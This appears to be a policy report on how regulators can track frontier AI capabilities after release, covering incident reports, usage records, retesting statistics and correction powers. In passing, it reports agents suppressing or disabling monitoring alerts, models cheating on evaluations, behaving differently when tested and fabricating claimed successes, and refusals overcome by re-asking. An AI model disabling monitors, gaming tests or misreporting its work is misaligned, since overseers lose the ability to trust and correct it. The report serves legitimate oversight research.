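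Developers can also share what they learn voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from informal briefings, in which a developer might tell a government agency about a novel capability. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the forum's members have also agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" with one another, but it found the details unclear. An informal briefing can reach officials well before any harm occurs. Such briefings are a good supplement to a legal duty but a poor replacement for one, because a company can stop giving them when the news becomes embarrassing.

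### The Commission's questions

The European Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but still did not know how many incidents there had been when its AI Office sent the two companies further questions on 6 November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

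The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a further question about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If that trend continues, incident reports will become less complete as incidents become more serious, because developers cannot report what their monitors did not record.

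The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The sources suggested that it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would avoid the argument that the Act does not cover testing.

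### Three kinds of usage data

Incidents are rare compared with ordinary use, and a popular model leaves records of millions of tasks. In theory, an authority could learn about a new ability from these records before anything goes wrong. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information available after release into three kinds.

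| Kind of information | Examples | Who usually has it | What it can show about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and use of the model | Number of users; volume of use by sector or region | Hosts, meaning the developers or cloud companies that run the model | Little directly, but it shows where a new ability would matter most |
| Use of applications | Purpose of requests; how often the model uses tools; activity logs | Companies that build products on the model | Which tasks the model completes in real conditions |
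| Impacts and incidents | Accidents, near misses, effects on jobs or public services | Developers, victims, public bodies, researchers | That an ability exists, and sometimes what it can lead to |

The paper's main argument is that these records are more useful in combination. If electricity companies double their use of a model, this might mean only that the model has become cheaper. If application logs also show agents completing maintenance jobs that they used to hand back to an engineer, the model or its scaffold has probably improved. The authority could then use a near miss at one of those companies to decide which safeguard to look at first.

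Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin cheaply, by collecting reports of harm from public sources, and then request specific figures from companies. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies, and this arrangement could be a model for AI usage statistics. Voluntary requests are quicker to arrange than new laws, but the most cooperative companies may not be the ones whose information an authority most needs.

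Much of this information would be more useful for other policy goals than for tracking capability. Regional usage figures, for example, might show a government which areas are adopting AI, but they would be almost no help in judging whether a model can now write working malware. An authority with limited staff should start with logs of tool use and completed tasks.

### What misuse reports disclose

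Some developers publish reports on misuse of their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the work. It also said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up.

A developer's report of an attack that used its model is valuable evidence of what the model can do because it describes a determined attacker, real targets, and the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. A benchmark score rarely covers all three. But the developer decides which cases to publish, and it can describe only those it caught. Such reports also usually leave out technical details that could help other attackers, so outside testers have too little information to repeat the result. An authority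 could ask for those details in confidence.

The number of published cases can fall even if misuse has not, because the developer may have changed its detection methods or attackers may have moved to open-weight models. Stein and colleagues point out that people can run such models on their own hardware, where no central host collects records of use.

### Privacy, confidentiality and intent

Privacy is the most serious objection to collecting usage records. People discuss their health, work and politics with chatbots and expect the conversations to stay private. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

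That narrower approach suits capability monitoring well. An authority needs to know that a model completed a task and under what conditions, but usually not who asked. A developer could search its own logs, remove personal details and send the authority a short description of the task, the tools and the result. However, the authority would again depend on the developer to choose what to search for.

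Confidentiality is a separate problem. A company that builds a product on someone else's model expects the host to protect its business data, and figures on how much each sector uses a model could show competitors where to find customers. Stein and colleagues also warn against promising companies complete secrecy, because such promises have created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries.

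Users' intentions are often unclear from the records. A request to find flaws in a company's network might come from a criminal or from a security consultant hired by the company. This makes it hard to count cases of misuse, but it matters less for judging ability, because a model that found a real flaw has the skill regardless of who asked.

However, a log may show that a model wrote a plausible attack program, but not whether the program worked. In the spying campaign, Claude's claims of success were sometimes false. A record of use is therefore best treated as a lead, which a tester can check by giving the model the same kind of task in a controlled setting.

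### What monitoring practice still lacks

In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. The survey drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few validated methods, established practices or common terms.

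Some of the gaps they list would directly affect an authority looking for new abilities. Companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents. Logs are hard to collect when one product runs across many computers. The organisations also struggle to detect gradual changes in performance or deceptive behaviour. The experts had not settled how often to monitor or how much to leave to automated tools, and they repeatedly asked for more guidance, including on incident monitoring.

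The survey sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attacks and misuse, complies with the rules, and benefits society. None of them directly covers whether a model can now do something it could not do before. A customer-service agent could work as intended while the model behind it had become capable of a serious cyberattack. A company could therefore monitor all six categories well without checking for the change that would most concern a regulator.

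## Retesting released models and reading outside research

Incident reports and usage records can suggest that a released model has become more capable, but someone usually has to retest the model to find out. The tester needs access to the model, a baseline for comparison and a test that is still hard enough to measure anything. An authority can also read outside research, which costs less than testing, but that research often covers older models.

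### Two runs instead of one

Suppose a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks when a regulator took its baseline in January. In October, users start claiming that it can do much more. A retest would have five steps:

1. Obtain access, ideally to a version of the model without its safeguards.
2. Identify the exact version, and make sure it stays the same throughout the test.
3. Repeat the January test with the same tasks, scaffold, token budget and scoring.
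4. Test the model again with the best current scaffold and a much larger budget.
5. Report both scores, with the conditions behind each.

The repeat of the January test shows whether the model has changed, because everything else is the same. The full-effort test shows what a skilled user could get out of the model now. Suppose the model solves 42 of 100 tasks in the repeat and 65 with full effort. The repeat score differs from the January score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance, so the model has probably not changed, and most of the rise comes from better tools and more computing.

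If the regulator ran only the full-effort test, it would see a rise from 40 to 65 and would not know whether to ask the developer about an update. Running only the repeat would lead it to conclude that nothing had changed, even though users now have a much more capable tool.

| Repeat, compared with the baseline | Full effort, compared with the repeat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | The test found no new ability |
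| About the same | Higher | The model is unchanged, but new tools or a larger budget bring out more |
| Higher | About the same | The developer improved the model, or the test tasks leaked into its training data |
| Higher | Higher | The model changed, and there is more to bring out |
| Lower | Any result | An update made the model worse at these tasks, or new safeguards are blocking the test |

A model's name often doesn't identify its version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A baseline recorded only as "Mythos Preview" would not have shown this difference.

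A mistake in the test setup can also look like a change in the model. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced one of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in how it was running the model. A regulator could do the same before accusing a developer of an unreported update.

The full-effort test should ideally produce scores at several budgets, to show what anyone from a person with little money to a well-funded group could do with the model.

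### Keeping refusals out of the score

Suppose a model solves 50 tasks, fails 30 and refuses to attempt 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done what it declined to do. She calls this a defensible decision about which error to prefer.

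OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as successes is cautious for a single test but causes problems in a retest. If the developer has since trained the model to refuse more often, its score may rise under this rule, or fall if refusals count as failures, even though its ability hasn't changed. The tester should at least use the same rule for both tests and report the number of refusals.

A better solution is to measure ability on a version that rarely refuses, then test the safeguards separately on the product that customers use. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The ability test measures what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and the safeguard test shows how hard it is to get past them.

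A chemistry benchmark called DualChem shows how different the results for ability and safeguards can be. It has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and Scale AI developed it under a partnership with the US center. Scale tested about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. But even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. Accuracy measures a model's ability, while its willingness to answer reflects its safeguards, which a developer could fix without making the model worse at chemistry.

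### Who can run a retest

AISI depends on developers' cooperation, which has limits. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Once a model is on sale, AISI can test the public product much as any customer could. It still needs the developer's help to get a version without safeguards, so a refusal would affect the ability test most.

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also promised access at both stages. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased.

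The center's capacity is a bigger problem than its access. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center had an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and, according to two former officials, asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its research. Unpublished results can still inform US officials, but state regulators, the AI Office and outside researchers cannot check them or compare them with their own.

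The AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models without the provider's agreement, including models already on the market. So far, it is only known to have requested information.

Martino Lena argues that access will not be enough, because providers still largely decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of the points at which providers make these choices, so that the AI Office can compare them. This criticism applies most strongly when the AI Office reviews a provider's own tests. In a retest, the office could set the budget, the scaffold and the stopping point itself, but it would need staff who know how to choose them.

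Independent evaluators are in the least secure position. AP points out that developers can limit their access and stop using them. The EU's code of practice helps by requiring signatories to give some evaluators free access, including to a version of the model with few safeguards. Elsewhere, an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may have to worry that the company won't invite it back.

### Executive Order 14409

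The newest federal testing policy in the United States focuses on the period before release. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

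Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the public release may come later. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing or approval requirement.

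The order does little to address new information about models already on the market. It requires the agencies to maintain their benchmarking process, which they could use to test a released model, but it doesn't require them to do so. It also creates no channel for developers to report new findings. If someone built a scaffold that gave an older model the hacking ability of a covered one, the order would not require a new review of that model.

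On 3 August, the White House said the framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The text of the order is public, but without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies went further than the order and included any testing of models after their release.

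The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that models could go without voluntary review if major developers declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow. It also noted that the review period might be too short to find the risks.

The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would soon mean little. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical details should be classified, but points out that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and yearly figures on how many models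 it reviewed and what it decided.

This division seems right. Secrecy protects the test questions, but publishing the number of reviews seems unlikely to help anyone cheat. De Mooy also argues that the government should look for material changes made after a model's main training, which would bring the policy closer to post-deployment monitoring.

### How tests wear out

A regulator can repeat a baseline test for as long as it likes, but the result eventually stops being informative. One reason is that models approach the maximum score. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrate this:

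| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 96% | 99% | 3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| PortBench (moving software to another programming language) | 44% | 78% | 34 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32% | 71% | 39 points |

The maths test has little room left to show a difference between the two models, so it makes them look almost equally capable. A retest of GPT-5.5 on it could find an improvement of one point at most. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the exercises, so that score is less certain than the others.

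A test can also have too few difficult tasks. METR's suite for measuring time horizons had 228 tasks, but only five took a skilled human 16 hours or more. One extra success on those five raises the success rate for them by 20 percentage points, so the suite provides little information about models that can complete most tasks of that length.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how uncertain the results had become. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, it would take about 18 months to grow that much. A regulator that compared two models' time horizons without checking how METR had scored cheating could mistake a difference in scoring for an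 improvement in capability.

Testers should decide how to score cheating before they run a test, and they should read what the model did as well as its final answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may make a serious mistake along the way and still book the correct flight, so a test that checks only the booking would miss the mistake. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

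Leaked questions are another problem, because a model that has seen the answers in training will look more capable than it is, so governments want their own tests. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

When a worn-out test is replaced, the old baseline no longer applies. AISI therefore keeps a fixed set of 70 short hacking tasks, out of a full suite of 96, for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the fixed set to match open-weight models with closed ones of similar ability. The matches stayed the same when AISI checked them on the full suite with up to 50 million tokens per task.

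CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from all the results together. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

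A regulator can retire easy tasks and add harder ones while keeping the same scale, as long as enough models have been tested on both sets. But a single number for each model can hide a gain on one dangerous task.

### Testing open-weight models without permission

An authority can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, by downloading the weights, running them on computers it controls and removing the safeguards itself. A downloaded copy does not change, which also removes the version problem. If a repeat of the baseline test gives a different score, the cause is chance or the setup. Any larger gain in the full-effort test must come from something added to the model.

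Governments have used this freedom mostly to study Chinese models. Before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that the model improved only modestly on the older DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematical reasoning.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows what an independent test can add. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI, a US agency, might have an interest in making Chinese models look weak, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which limits its ability to pick unfavourable ones.

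CAISI's token budgets are a better reason for caution. It allowed one million tokens, weighted by type, for the hacking exercises. In the UK study of token budgets, models were still improving on similar exercises at 50 million tokens. CAISI gave every model the same budget, so the comparison is fair at that level, but the scores probably understate what each model could do with more tokens.

Researchers also use such evaluations to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the average lag since January had been four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

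| Source and date | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |

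The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro from CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK differ by three months. Both can be right, because CAISI averaged over five fields and AISI tested only hacking. AISI is more confident in its results on short tasks than in those from simulated attacks, because it has far fewer simulated attacks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck in a long attack lacked hacking skill or had lost track of its plan.

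AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag has shortened. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, it was six to ten months for hacking.

These figures describe the past, though. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, so an authority should test each leading open-weight model rather than rely on the average lag.

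Open-weight models may be more dangerous than these tests suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and it thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

The cost is also much lower. At list prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Repeated attempts could help a lot on a step that the model completes occasionally, though not on one it can never complete. A regulator can make the same number of attempts for the same price, which makes thorough testing easier too.

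### What research papers can tell a regulator

Academic research covers many more tasks than governments can test, including medicine, law and education. But researchers often test models that others have already surpassed, which is the main weakness of this research as a source of information about capabilities. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often this happens. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They used Epoch AI's index to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test.

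The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

However, many papers do not state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated those dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

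Errors in the estimated test dates could explain part of the difference. Suppose researchers tested the best available model in March, a better one came out in May, and the audit dated the test to June. The researchers would appear to have ignored a model that did not exist when they ran their test. In Epoch AI's recent figures, eight points correspond to about four months, so dates estimated three or four months too late could explain the whole difference.

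The papers with stated test dates may also be unusual, because researchers who report the date are probably more careful and may try harder to use a current model. If so, 3.52 points understates the gap across the literature as a whole. The typical gap plausibly lies between the two figures, and both support the conclusion that most papers test models below the frontier.

Neither figure includes the time between the test and someone reading the results. Even results from the best model available at the time of testing can be a year out of date when a regulator finds them.

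Age explains only part of the gap, because researchers sometimes choose a smaller or cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o. They also often omit test conditions. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

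Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such limitations could compound. If nine aspects of a test each reduced performance to 90% of its full level, the combined result would be 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%. They acknowledge that this is a simplification because it assumes the effects are independent, whereas a good scaffold can partly make up for a weak prompt. They did not repeat any of the tests, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a better model.

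A regulator should rely longer on papers showing that a model completed a dangerous task than on papers showing that a model failed. Later models and scaffolds will usually do at least as well, so a reported success remains good evidence for years, while a reported failure may be out of date before the paper is published.

Research on older models is also more useful for post-deployment monitoring than the audit might suggest. A two-year-old model may still be on sale and on the regulator's watch list, even if studying it reveals little about the frontier. If a paper gives the exact version and test conditions, its results can serve as the comparison for a retest. The audit comes with a 13-item reporting checklist and an online tool that reports on individual papers. A regulator could use both to decide which papers to read closely.

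### Faster public trackers

Public trackers report results much sooner than journals do. Epoch AI's May 2026 data on open-weight models included a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash released ten days before publication. The entry also identified the reasoning setting, which most papers on reasoning models do not disclose. ARC Prize published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched.

These trackers are designed to compare new models, so they are less useful for seeing how an old model has changed. A model's original score can stay on a leaderboard long after someone has found a way to get much better performance from the model. Combined scores also hide gains in specific skills, and they do not show whether a model's safeguards still work.

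Trackers are useful for deciding when to retest because they are fast. If a new scaffold raises the scores of several models on a public leaderboard, an authority can try that scaffold on the older models on its own list, starting with those closest to a capability threshold.

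## Judging a finding and acting on it

When a retest produces a higher score, an authority has to decide whether the rise is real, whether the ability is new, and whether it matters enough to justify limiting a product that people depend on.

### Three successes against six

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how hard it can be to tell whether a rise in capability is real. One version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but with only 10 attempts per version, the difference could be due to chance.

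Before doing any statistics, a tester should check that the test conditions matched, especially the token budget, because some models were still making progress on this attack at 100 million tokens. The tester should also check that the model did not succeed by exploiting a fault in the simulation.

Even if the conditions match, the difference could be luck, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 11% to 60% for the older version and 31% to 83% for the newer one, so both could have a true rate of 45%.

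An exact test shows how easily luck could produce this gap. Suppose the two versions are equally good, so that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed, and in 31,060 of them the older version gets three successes or fewer. The probability of that is

31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

Doubling this to count equally large gaps in the older version's favour gives a p-value of about 0.37, so two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

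However, this doesn't show that the versions are equally good. If the tester starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each version, the same results make it about 90% likely that the newer version is better. The data can't rule out luck, but they favour an improvement, so an authority would be wrong to report "no significant change" and stop investigating.

The obvious next step is to run more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of attempts needed for each version is

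n ≈ (1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

A smaller difference takes many more attempts to detect. Telling 30% from 45% would take about 160 attempts for each version. The tester should fix the number in advance, because adding attempts until the result looks significant will raise too many false alarms.

This kind of test cost $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, so 84 attempts at that price would cost about $7,100. Testing a model five times as expensive would cost about $36,000, which is still little compared with the cost of wrongly restricting a popular product. The tester can also learn more from each attempt by recording how many of the 32 steps the model completed, because a count of completed attacks doesn't distinguish an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 2.

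### One success and ten failures

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the question. If an authority wants to know whether the older version can complete the attack at all, one genuine success is enough. The older version had three, so the authority doesn't need another 32 attempts.

Failures tell the authority much less. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate p could still be high enough to worry about. The largest rate that would produce ten failures in a row at least 5% of the time satisfies

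(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The tester would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 5%, and that bound would apply only to the scaffold and token budget used in the test.

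The same calculation shows why the difference between the two Mythos versions may matter less than it seems. An attacker with five attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if the true success rate were 30%, and a 99% chance if it were 60%. If the authority is concerned about whether an attacker could eventually succeed, both versions call for a similar response. In a real attack, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so a higher success rate on the first try would matter more than this calculation suggests.

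An authority also has to ask whether other models on the market already have the same ability. If several do, restricting this one will achieve little. The finding may still show that the developer's risk assessment was wrong, but that is a reason to correct the assessment and look for other errors in it, not necessarily to withdraw the model.

### Safety margins

The safety buffer (or safety margin) that Davidson and colleagues recommended means acting before a model reaches the capability threshold. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step attack 60% of the time. If the developer waits for 6 successes in 10 attempts, it has a 37% chance of missing a model that has just reached the threshold.

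The table compares this rule with two others. A false alarm here means a model with a true rate of only 30% sets off the alert.

| Alert rule | Chance of a false alarm at a true rate of 30% | Chance of missing a true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more successes in 10 | 5% | 37% |
| 4 or more successes in 10 | 35% | 5% |
| 19 or more successes in 42 | 3% | 2% |

With only ten attempts, a margin reduces missed changes at the price of many more false alarms. More attempts reduce both. (Comparing one model with a fixed threshold takes fewer attempts than comparing two models, because only one success rate is unknown.)

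A margin also has to cover errors that more attempts can't fix, such as those from a poor scaffold. It can be smaller if retests are frequent. If it is too large, so many models will trigger the alert that people stop taking it seriously.

### When to act on weak evidence

After a false alarm, users lose a service they rely on, the developer loses revenue and staff time, and people are less likely to believe the next warning. If the authority misses a real change, safeguards that are too weak stay in place, possibly until someone gets hurt.

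Let q be the probability that the dangerous ability is real, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the harm that the response would prevent if the ability is real. Responding is worthwhile if

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

If a temporary cap on requests would do one-twentieth as much harm as it would prevent, it is worth imposing when the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. If shutting the model down would do as much harm as it would prevent, the probability should be above 50%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the comparison shows why the same uncertain finding can justify a mild response and not a severe one. It also favours responses that the authority can quickly reverse while testers collect more evidence.

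### From blocking a user to shutting down a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the most detailed list of responses. It recommends that developers prepare to restrict a released model quickly, whether by limiting who can use it, how often, with which features and for what purposes, or by shutting it down fully. Developers can combine these measures to suit the threat. For instance, filtering outputs is a good way to stop a model from giving out pathogen designs, while capping requests reduces the scale of a disinformation campaign.

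The table arranges the responses roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | Examples | Cost to people who depend on the model | EU, under Article 93 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block accounts; cap requests per hour | Small for most; some honest users lose access | The Commission can request it to reduce a risk | No general federal power |
| Limits on features or uses | Remove tools or fine-tuning; ban high-stakes uses | Products that need the feature stop working | As above | No general federal power |
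| Stronger safeguards | New filters; more training to refuse | The model refuses more harmless requests | As above | No general federal power; obtained by negotiation in June 2026 |
| Partial withdrawal | Approved customers only; everyone else gets an older model | Most users lose the best model | The Commission can request a restriction | Export licensing, on a disputed reading of the law |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market | Every product built on it needs a replacement | The Commission can request withdrawal or recall | No general power; an export order had this effect in June 2026 |

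O'Brien and colleagues illustrate a mild response with a fictional company that lets customers send its model more prompts per hour, without changing the model. The higher cap makes autonomous agents built by outsiders practical for the first time, and some people use them for political sabotage and to steal trade secrets. The company again leaves the model unchanged and restores the old cap for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

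Stronger safeguards also leave the model's abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability to produce them. Someone who later finds a way around the training could still use that capability.

Partial withdrawal protects the most important customers, but someone has to choose them. When the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with approved access to restricted models and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. She expects smaller firms and researchers will never have the standing to negotiate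 access.

Shutting down a model causes more disruption as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either. Withdrawing a model that a hospital has used for a year would be much more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and to write them into contracts.

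Developers also have reasons to avoid severe responses. A company that withdraws its model loses money and customers, and a less careful competitor may gain both. One remedy is to share the authority to stop, as Toyota does by letting any operator on its production lines pull a cord to pause production. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies consider similar arrangements and decide in advance which findings lead to which response, so that managers don't have to make the whole decision under pressure.

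### Who can order a response

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest power to correct a released model. The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an AI Office evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

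These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to models already on the market, so a new finding about an unchanged model can start the process. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Under Article 94, providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the authority can skip this step in an emergency.

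The United States has no equivalent federal law, and testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. California's SB 53 allows financial penalties but not the withdrawal of a model, so the state's attorney general is relying on older laws to seek court-ordered changes at OpenAI. That route requires a legal violation and can take years. The UK AI Security Institute can't order a response either.

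### Why nobody can recall open weights

Every response in the table depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because access restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

An order under Article 93 could still require the provider to stop distributing the model. Download sites could remove it, and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would inconvenience casual users. But someone who already has a copy and the necessary hardware could keep using it. US export controls would probably help even less, because they exempt software that is already widely available.

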